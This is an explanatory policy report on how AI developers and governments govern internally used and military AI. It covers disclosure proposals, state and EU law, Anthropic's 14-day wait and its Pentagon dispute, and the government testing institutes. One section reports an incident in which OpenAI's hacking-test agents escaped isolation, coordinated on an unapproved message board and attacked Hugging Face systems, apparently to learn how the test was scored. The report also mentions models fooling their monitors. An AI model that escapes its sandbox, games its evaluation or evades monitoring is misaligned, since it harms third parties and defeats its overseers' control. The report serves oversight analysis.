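Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on their internal models' capabilities, uses and safeguards, and on the rules for staff. Answers to some of their questions would help a great deal in judging whether protection matches risk. For example, they ask how long internal models work without human direction, what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tested if a model can consistently fool its monitors. The answer on human review would show how thorough the supervision is, which Anthropic's 26% figure does not measure.

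Charnock and colleagues also define an internally deployed model more broadly than Kwon and Casper, who mean systems available only inside the developer's organisation. Their definition includes any model that does privileged work inside the organisation, such as research, training or maintaining core systems, even if customers can use it too. This broader definition fits the danger better, because if Claude helps write the code that trains its successor, releasing the same model to the public doesn't make that work safer.

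Disclosure can also do harm. A breakdown of compute could reveal a company's plans and prompt rivals to speed up their research. Details of monitoring could help attackers or misaligned models avoid it. Charnock and colleagues think companies can avoid most of these problems by publishing only general summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. To limit the work involved, a company could report its internal models' test scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

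They recognise that this won't remove the risk of embarrassment, because regulators may dislike what they read. That risk may explain more of the companies' reluctance than concern about trade secrets does. A company that has reviewed few of the changes to its training process has a reason to hide the number even if rivals could learn nothing from it.

### Two cases at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused and later resumed internal use of a model built for long tasks. The pause shows that a company can withdraw a model from its staff, which is easier than withdrawing a product from paying customers. But OpenAI stopped the model only after internal use had begun, which suggests that its earlier checks were too weak or couldn't reproduce the conditions of real work. The second problem is likely to grow as tasks get longer, because an hour-long test reveals little about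 what a model will do over several days.

OpenAI also decided by itself when the model was safe enough to return. That decision may have been right, and the pause is evidence that the company was willing to give up some of the model's value for safety, at least for a time. But outsiders learned about the case from OpenAI, whose safeguards were in question, and would have had difficulty discovering it otherwise.

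The breach of Hugging Face happened the same month, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards for the test. They were supposed to be isolated, but from July 11 to 13 they broke into Hugging Face's real systems. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, not at stealing the answers.

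Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, a week after the attack had ended, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

A test of hacking skills needs a model that will try to hack, so the reduced safeguards were not the weakest part of the arrangement. But they left isolation and monitoring to prevent almost all the harm. The isolation failed, and the monitoring didn't catch the attack in time. OpenAI's monitoring priorities had left some runs uncovered, and those priorities were wrong in this case, even if OpenAI had set them by its best estimate of risk.

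The July breach also shows that a model can do damage outside the company before its release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that a more capable system that behaved similarly could do far more damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his forecast that, within six to 12 months, misaligned agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

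### How the law treats internal use

Most product law applies when a company sells something. The EU's AI Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which Kwon and Casper read as including internal deployment within the EU. The Act exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research and development, but they argue that using AI to develop commercial models shouldn't qualify for this exemption.

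It is less clear whether the Act covers the models themselves. For general-purpose models, the Act's scope provision mentions only those that a company places on the market. However, one of the Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, treats a model as being on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. This reading would cover most internal models, because developers usually connect them to tools and other software. Kwon and Casper note that important boundaries in these provisions remain untested.

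Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models promise to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market. But they set their own risk tiers and decide whether a change is large enough to require a new assessment. They must give regulators a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For a model used only internally, regulators would mainly receive a general description of the company's safety process and notice of any serious incidents.

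California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address internal use more explicitly. Both require large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also review their assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, and send regulators a confidential summary of internal risks every quarter. The public report required before deployment doesn't cover models that stay inside the company, because both laws define deployment as giving a model to a third party.

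Neither law defines "extensively". A company could argue that a hundred researchers trying out a model are still developing it, while a regulator might regard the same work as extensive use. Regulators also receive summaries without the underlying test results and have no independent way to check the summaries.

New York's RAISE Act requires developers to register and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's law allows 15 days and has no register, but it protects employees with safety duties who report problems. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. RAISE applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

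Quarterly summaries may also be too infrequent. Anthropic completed its latest internal models roughly one to two months apart, so a new model could finish training, help build another and become outdated between two summaries. Kwon and Casper describe a similar problem with a single model. If a company assesses a model in January and then makes small changes to it every day, the model may be much more capable by March even though no single change was large enough to report.

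These rules may not cover the Hugging Face breach because it happened during a test. The EU's Act excludes testing before a company puts a system on the market or into service. The two state laws leave open whether a large test counts as extensive internal use. All three laws require some reporting of serious incidents, but these reports help only after an incident has occurred.

A proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators demand code, training data and model weights from developers, but its ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only outside the company. Regulators would also have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper call this circular, because regulators need information about internal systems before they can use their power to demand it.

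Requiring more paperwork won't necessarily change what companies do. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which thezvi takes as a sign that a company may give regulators one document and work from another. A separate document could also be a sensible way to meet the law's exact wording. Regulators would need to see the company's actual decisions to tell which explanation is right.

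Amodei has proposed rules that would close several of these gaps. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists his five principles for a law on frontier AI. Developers would have to assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model, when they begin using it internally, and when they release it. Authorities could stop a model's training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to society. The rules would therefore cover models used inside a company even if it never sold them.

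An earlier draft bill that Anthropic promoted in Washington was much weaker, according to Tech Trenches. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft dates from October, so Anthropic may have changed its mind by the time Amodei published his principles on November 30. A new draft with the broader powers would be better evidence of such a change than his essay.

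### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time and has postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

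The delay is meant to give human researchers time to study a new model before it helps build its successor. Safety and security research is exempt once Anthropic confirms that the model is safe to use internally. This exemption makes sense because researchers need to work with a model to find its flaws, and it gives safety work a two-week head start.

But many projects advance both safety and capability. If Anthropic classified them as capability work, as it did when it reported its compute shares, the exemption would be fairly narrow. If it exempted any project with some safety benefit, much of its ordinary research could continue.

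A waiting period that starts when training ends would do little if researchers had already used an unfinished version of the model for capability work. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that its staff used Mythos widely "during the later stages of its development". To be effective, the rule would have to cover unfinished versions as well.

The 14-day wait probably slows Anthropic only modestly, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes capability research 20% faster than the old one did, the company loses 2.8 days of progress at the old pace. If the new model doubles the pace, it loses 14 days. Because the loss grows with the size of the improvement, a company has the most reason to abandon the rule when a new model is a great advance, which is also when researchers most need time to understand it.

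Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for frontier models with greatly improved capabilities, and to let the responsible agency extend it. In the example of a 20% improvement, this would set progress back 12 to 18 days. If Anthropic kept finishing models one to two months apart and each counted as a large improvement, it would often have a newer model before it could use the last one for capability research. Its research would then always depend on a model one or two generations behind its best.

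Competition plausibly explains the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90. A company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, while a legal requirement would delay them all. In October, thezvi read Anthropic's prospectus as saying that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, it would slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic's 14-day wait goes further than that, but it is still far below the standard that its chief executive considers right for everyone.

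Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can currently check that it keeps to the rule. Anthropic decides which projects count as capability research, and it has not said that anyone will record which computing jobs used the new model or publish the record. Tech Trenches also cites Amodei's own remark that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

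Despite this objection, Anthropic may follow the rule, and even an unverified wait may reduce risk if staff take it seriously. Verification also seems technically feasible. An evaluator with access to the company's systems could check the date training ended against the logs of later jobs, then examine a sample of projects for which staff claimed the safety exemption. Anthropic already has outside evaluators who could do this, and Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge where safety research ends and capability research begins.

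Whether evaluators could do so in practice depends on what they can see. According to thezvi, AI companies have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Some of the findings that most influenced the conclusions about risk in METR's November report were also redacted from the public version. An evaluator could check the 14-day wait without publishing any research secrets, but would need access to the records of Anthropic's most sensitive projects, which the company has the strongest commercial reasons to keep from outsiders.

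## Civilian rules and military exemptions for governments' own AI

Governments have written safety rules for their own use of AI, but most of these rules do not cover national security uses. In the United States, a civilian agency that uses AI to decide who gets a federal loan must test the system first and, where appropriate, let applicants appeal. An agency that builds AI into a weapon follows different rules, and outsiders see much less of how it applies them.

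### High-impact AI in civilian agencies

M-25-21, the memorandum that governs civilian agencies, comes from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It lists 15 kinds of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, safety systems in critical infrastructure, face recognition by police and decisions about benefits. A use stays on the list even if a person approves each decision. But an official may document that a particular use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact, for example because the AI's output isn't a main basis for the decision.

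Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. Before deployment, they must test the system and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment. Agencies must also monitor the AI in use, train its operators, keep it under human oversight, offer affected people a human review and a chance to appeal, and collect feedback from users and the public. Vought gave agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they follow these practices. An agency that doesn't comply must stop using the AI.

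Only an agency's chief AI officer may waive one of these practices. The officer can't delegate the decision and must base it on a written risk assessment of the specific system, report it to OMB within 30 days and confirm it every year. These conditions are fairly strict, but Vought also wants the chief AI officer to "champion their agency's AI goals", so the person who decides whether a safeguard can be dropped is also responsible for getting the agency to use more AI. Anthropic's chief executive has a similar conflict when he approves a release.

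Pilot programmes are exempt if they are small, short and certified by the chief AI officer. This exemption could matter more than the waivers, because most of the uses agencies reported for 2025 were still in pilot or earlier phases, according to FedScoop. A pilot is a sensible way to learn about a system before many people depend on it, but the exemption becomes a loophole if an agency keeps extending the pilot.

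### What the inventories show

Agencies have to list their AI uses every year. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024. NASA reported 425, up about 2,260%, and accounts for roughly a fifth of the total rise. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that better reporting and real growth had probably both contributed.

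*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, AI Analytics' unofficial register of agencies' entries, lists 445 uses as high-impact, about 12% of the total. It reports that for each required safeguard, roughly seven in ten agencies state nothing, and it finds an appeal process for only 16 systems.

These numbers don't measure how many systems comply. An agency may have tested a system without recording the test in the inventory, and some systems, such as those for fire safety, don't need an appeals process. The entries also describe 2025, when agencies still had time to meet the deadline. But the inventory is one of the few places where the public can check compliance, and they can't tell from a blank entry whether a system was tested. The next inventory will be better evidence because it will be the first after the deadline.

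Errors in high-impact systems can have very different consequences. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses REACH VET to search health records for veterans at high risk of suicide, so that clinicians can contact them. A false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary phone call, though the program can also miss a veteran in danger. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use Mobile Fortify, a phone app, to identify people by their faces, and a false match can lead to the detention of the wrong person. In the 2025 inventory of its parent department, Homeland Security, ICE described the app as high-impact and already deployed, although its impact assessment wasn't finished. The deadline hadn't passed, but if safety work were allocated by risk, an assessment like this one would have been among the first to be ready.

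Waivers are harder to count because each agency publishes its own summaries. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report waivers along with their inventories. Under the previous rules, OMB gave 206 AI uses extensions of up to a year to comply, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. Agencies most often wanted more time to complete independent evaluations, reduce emerging risks and assess impacts, according to the government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. When reviewing extension requests, OMB considered, among other things, whether taking the AI offline would interrupt critical services.

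These extensions were temporary exemptions, at least where agencies received them because they couldn't do without the system. The evaluations that agencies postponed are the checks most likely to show that a system shouldn't be in use.

Some agencies have since improved their procedures. FedScoop reports that the Department of Labor introduced a form for checking high-impact uses and the Department of Energy set up a working group. Homeland Security describes its approach as "risk-based and mission-essential". Those two principles can conflict because the systems most essential to the mission are also the hardest to switch off when they fail a test.

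### Where the civilian rules stop

Vought's memorandum doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (House Republican Policy Committee, 2026) defines such systems as those that involve intelligence activities, codebreaking and encryption for national security, command of military forces, or equipment integral to a weapon. Intelligence agencies don't have to follow the minimum practices for their other AI either, though Vought encourages them to.

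Within the Department of Defense, the memorandum applies to AI that screens applicants for ordinary civilian jobs but not to AI that helps officers command troops. Vought's list of presumed high-impact uses includes attacks that could seriously injure people, so OMB recognises the danger. However, most military systems used for such attacks fall outside its rules.

The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by public bodies or private contractors. Because the use must be exclusive, the Act does apply if a police force starts using a military face recognition system for ordinary law enforcement.

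The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention doesn't cover national defence. Countries may also exempt activities that protect their national security interests, as long as those activities are consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

| Rules | What they leave out | What applies instead |
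| --- | --- | --- |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI in national security systems | Presidential and defence department policies, some of them classified |
| EU AI Act | AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | National law and international law |
| Council of Europe convention | National defence and, if a country chooses, national security activities | International law, including human rights obligations |

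The legal reason for the exemptions is that EU member states have kept responsibility for their own national security. Some civilian rules are also impractical for military AI, since a public inventory would reveal targets to an enemy and a soldier can't offer an appeal in the middle of a battle. These reasons justify keeping some information secret and adapting some safeguards, but they are much weaker reasons to skip testing a system before it is used or having it reviewed by someone who didn't build it.

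### The rules for national security AI

In the United States, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, is the main replacement for the civilian rules. It requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing. It also forbids unlawful surveillance and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for how their people use AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to adopt AI faster while keeping clear lines of accountability.

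Trump left most of the detail to later documents. Agencies had 90 days, until September 3, to produce a policy on governing AI in national security systems, a classified annex and an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The governance policy is supposed to be as consistent as possible with Vought's civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". Standard testing methods were due a month later. The strength of the safeguards will depend on these documents, not all of which will be public.

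The new memorandum also repealed an October 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. The Biden administration's framework had banned some uses, such as removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and had set minimum practices for other high-impact uses. The repeal doesn't by itself allow everything the framework banned, because other laws and policies may still forbid it. But outsiders can more easily check compliance with a published list of banned uses than with a general requirement that AI be controllable.

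Observers disagree about the direction of the change. Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), sees a more careful attitude than in the administration's first year, because the memorandum requires testing and bans unlawful surveillance. The privacy organisation EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), argues that the text only pays lip service to constitutional rights. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects that the update on autonomous weapons could radically change the American approach. Klare is right that the administration now asks for more testing than it did in 2025, but the memorandum contains fewer specific limits than the 2024 framework.

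It does have a waiver procedure, but agencies use it to justify keeping a supplier that the government considers uncooperative, rather than to justify a missing safeguard as in the civilian rules. National security agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policy. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year if national security requires it, and the agency reports the exception to two presidential advisers.

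### Speed as defence policy

In January 2026, five months before Trump's memorandum, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. In his view, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth doesn't define "alignment." He may mean it in the AI researchers' sense, but officials also often use the word for agreement between offices. The surrounding sentences, which are about how quickly the department learns and adopts new tools, fit either meaning. In both cases, he is prepared to accept more mistakes in return for speed.

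The claim that delay is riskier than deploying with less testing may be correct for some systems. Suppose, hypothetically, that a month of testing would prevent two deaths from errors in a system that detects incoming drones, but ten soldiers would die that month without it. The department should then deploy it at once. If the same month of testing would prevent five deaths from a system that proposes targets, and the delay would lead to one death, the department should wait. A general rule favoring speed would lead the department to deploy the second system too early.

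The strategy has seven lead projects. One gives chatbots to three million military and civilian staff. Another uses AI agents for tasks from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the process of finding and attacking a target. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on deployment speed for all seven. Allocation by risk would let the military deploy the chatbots faster than the targeting agents.

Several other instructions make safeguards harder to keep. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. A civilian agency would have to publish its decisions and assess each system's risks in writing, but the strategy doesn't require the board to do either. Hegseth also wants the latest commercial models in military use within 30 days of public release, and he made this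 a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. A month leaves little time for independent tests, so the department would have to rely heavily on the supplier's own tests.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of how much each system helps the military's missions, and an unreliable system should do badly on those. But usage and speed are easier to measure than rare failures, and a system that makes one catastrophic mistake a year could have excellent figures in the other eleven months.

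Congress has pushed somewhat in the other direction. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* notes that both armed services committees' versions of the 2026 defence bill included provisions for AI governance and for teams to assess and oversee models. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive requirements that Congress writes into law.

### Fewer people to oversee tests

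The Pentagon had cut its independent test office before Hegseth issued the strategy. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after complaints that weapons didn't work as well as the military and its suppliers claimed. Operational tests check whether a system works when ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions. The office oversees these tests and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress.

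In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 people to about 45: 30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. The official reason was that a review had found redundant work that the law didn't require and that slowed weapons delivery. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

The staff numbers probably understate the cut. If the expected savings all came from the roughly 48 lost positions, each would have cost more than $6 million a year, so most of the money must have gone to contractors and other expenses. Testing AI takes specialists who are scarce in government, and contractors are one way to get them.

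The cut doesn't prove that military AI is tested less well. The army, navy and air force do much of the testing through their own organisations, and the central office oversees ships and aircraft as well as software. If the office's functions really were redundant, little would change. But the department made the cut while preparing to use much more AI, which should have increased the need for independent testers. The case therefore looks more like an exemption than allocation by risk, because part of the official reason was speed and nobody appears to have taken over the office's role of giving Congress an independent view.

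### What companies change for military customers

Companies adapt their models, usage rules and support for national security work. In June 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. The company said these models understand intelligence documents better and refuse less often when working with classified material. It also said they went through the same safety tests as other Claude models.

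Fewer refusals don't necessarily mean less safety. Caution makes sense when a public chatbot receives what looks like a secret document, since the user may have stolen it. An analyst with a security clearance is supposed to read such documents, so refusing the analyst's request wastes time and prevents no harm. If the analyst's agency vets its staff properly, that vetting compensates for the missing refusals.

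Anthropic has also adjusted its usage policy, and since 2024 it has allowed selected government agencies to use Claude for lawful analysis of foreign intelligence, while keeping its bans on designing weapons and running disinformation campaigns. In its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI instead promised to run its models in the cloud, keep control of its own safety measures and have engineers with security clearances work with the department.

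On-site engineers can notice problems that a company would otherwise miss. This matters more on classified networks, where the company can't monitor use of its model as it would on a public website. But the engineers are also there to make the product useful, and secrecy rules may prevent them from telling their own colleagues about a dangerous use.

Trump's June memorandum weakens the companies' position further. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This stops a supplier from switching off a system that soldiers are using in battle. It also stops a company that discovers a dangerous flaw from restricting the model on its own, as OpenAI did with a model its own staff used. The government decides whether the repair goes ahead, so it needs people who understand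 the flaw.

Some restrictions remain strict even though they make the tools less useful. An official cited in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) said that staff using GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, can't build agents or connect a model to their inbox. With a personal Claude subscription at home, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The department may be limiting these functions for security, or it may not have built them yet. The official expected them to come eventually.

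### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the military used Claude in its classified systems. When the two sides negotiated terms in early 2026, Anthropic wanted to keep two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using the model for all lawful purposes. Hegseth's January strategy had already ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

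TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that Anthropic considered current models too unreliable to make lethal decisions on their own. Anthropic also argued that AI could make surveillance far more intrusive. The Pentagon argued that elected governments and their officers should decide how to fight, within the law, and that a private company shouldn't have a veto. A commander who plans an operation around an AI system needs to know that it won't refuse halfway through.

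The talks failed in February. Hegseth proposed obtaining Anthropic's technology under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Days later, on February 27, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the government had previously reserved this label for foreign adversaries. Military contractors had to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic.

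OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, with limits that looked similar. In a statement published in July, OpenAI said its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The two companies differed more over who would interpret the limits. The contract language OpenAI published in February lets the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, and its restriction on autonomous weapons applies where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said it had tied the contract to the rules in force at the time so that later changes wouldn't loosen it. Trump has since ordered a new version of the policy on autonomous weapons. Under OpenAI's terms, a dispute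 would depend on what the earlier rules mean, and the government's lawyers have a strong position on that question. Anthropic wanted its own restrictions to apply even to lawful uses.

Even if the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million in one year, it would have been less than 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in April. The designation threatened much more revenue because many large companies do business with the military, and Anthropic warned that it could lose billions. Anthropic still kept the two restrictions. This is one of the clearest cases of a developer refusing to exempt a strategically valuable customer, though the refusal may also have appealed to other customers and to Anthropic's own staff.

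Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation on March 26. If the Pentagon had real security concerns, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude". The military was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran at that time, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

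On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it publicly and had given Anthropic no chance to respond first. She also concluded that Anthropic had no backdoor into models on national security systems, and that its technology was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are hard to understand. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin considered the government's behaviour contradictory because officials were still discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work.

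The Pentagon won the other case on September 25, when the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that the company might design the model to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and allowed by the contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant.

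The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they apply different laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case requires a bad motive by the supplier, while the appeals court found no such requirement in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The dissenting judge thought both laws require it. The appeals court also asked only whether the department's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. The evidence included a case in which Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency.

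If the appeals court's reasoning means that the ability to build in refusals is enough to make a supplier a risk, the Pentagon could exclude almost any developer that has its own safeguards, because most frontier models refuse some dangerous requests. It hasn't done so, and OpenAI's contract suggests that it accepts some limits. But a company that wants military contracts now has a reason to ask for fewer limits. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic made a related argument when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, warning that companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

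Anthropic's request for the full court to rehear the case, filed on October 13, was still pending on November 20. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, supported Anthropic, and a think tank close to Trump supported the Pentagon. On November 18, the government asked the court to refuse the request, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed similar pro-executive rulings by its panels three times since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

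The Pentagon has been replacing Claude without waiting for the courts. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told reporters in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved away from Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven, a military system for analysing data and supporting operations, now uses models from OpenAI and xAI. Even a complete victory for Anthropic wouldn't require the Pentagon to use Claude again, since Lin herself wrote that the department may choose any supplier it likes. Other federal agencies can still use Anthropic's products under the September ruling.

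Michael's best argument, which doesn't depend on the dispute, is that the Pentagon made a mistake by relying on a single model, because any supplier can fall behind. Using several suppliers also makes the military less vulnerable if one model turns out to have a dangerous flaw. But it requires more testing, since each model fails in its own way and is updated often. Michael told Vincent that Maven users liked the newer ChatGPT models better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he didn't compare how often the models make mistakes.

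Neither court had to decide whether a current model can safely control a weapon. Anthropic's restriction depends on that technical question, which rulings on free speech and procurement law can't settle. The Pentagon could settle it by running tests and publishing enough of the results for outside experts to judge them.

### Outside scrutiny of the gravest uses

Defenders of the exemptions can point out that in some respects the military has stricter rules than most civilian agencies. Federal law requires operational tests before a major weapons programme can go into full production. The directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and that senior officials review certain weapons before development and again before use. Lawyers check whether new weapons comply with the laws of war. Officers who give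 unlawful orders can face a court martial, a more serious penalty than a civilian official risks for granting a bad waiver.

The chain of command also makes it clearer who is responsible. A commander remains responsible for an attack whatever software helped plan it, whereas a benefits agency and its software supplier can blame each other when the software wrongly rejects applicants. Classified tests can be more realistic than public ones, because testers can use real intelligence and simulate an enemy's actual methods.

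Critics reply that the uses with the gravest consequences get the least outside scrutiny. If an AI system wrongly denies someone a loan, that person can ask for a human review, and the agency has to report the system in a public inventory. But a family may never learn that AI was involved in wrongly identifying their home as a target. Nobody outside the government can count such errors, so public pressure can't correct them as it can with a failing benefits system.

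The military's testing law also fits commercial AI poorly. Congress designed it for ships, aircraft and missiles that take years to develop and then stay much the same. A chatbot that analysts start using to summarise intelligence may never count as a major weapons programme, even if commanders gradually come to rely on it when choosing targets. And a test of one version is weak evidence about the next if the department replaces its models within 30 days of each release.

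Holding commanders responsible after the fact is a weaker safeguard when they can't judge the system. An officer with 30 seconds to approve a model's proposed target may be legally responsible for a mistake they couldn't notice. Testers have to find such mistakes before deployment, so the chain of command can't make up for a smaller test office.

The Pentagon could address its critics' concerns without revealing what its systems can do. It could publish how many high-impact AI systems it uses, how many have passed an independent test and how many requirements the Barrier Removal Board has waived, and give the details to the congressional committees that already handle secret programmes. Civilian agencies have to publish more than that about software that processes loan applications. Trump's instruction to keep the new governance policy consistent with the civilian rules would allow such reporting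 if the officials writing the policy consider it appropriate.

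## How government testing institutes choose what to examine

Governments set rules for their own AI and also test the models that companies build. UK AISI and CAISI can look for dangers that a developer has missed, and neither makes money when a model is released. But their governments have other interests in AI, such as economic growth and staying ahead of China. Both institutes are much smaller than the companies whose models they test, so they have to choose which models and dangers to examine.

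### Money, staff and powers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the total at about $15 million, because CAISI is also spending half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

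Two comparisons with Britain give different ratios but imply similar annual budgets for UK AISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the $10 million as about an eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which implies about $80 million. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, which implies slightly less than $90 million.

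DSIT, the British science and technology department that ran UK AISI until July 2026, reported that the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. Even spread over four years, that would add £30 million a year, more than CAISI's whole budget.

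American lawmakers from both parties want to give CAISI more money. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the institute needs closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told him that it's hard to recruit testers who could earn much more at a company.

| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual budget | Roughly $80–90 million before the October 2026 increase | $10 million, plus part of a loan | Part of the European Commission's budget |
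| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's total staff | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and economists |
| Access to models | Agreements with developers | Agreements with developers | Legal power to demand documents and test models |
| Power over a release | None | None | Can restrict or withdraw a model and fine its developer |
| Political home | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | Commerce Department, with growing White House control | European Commission |

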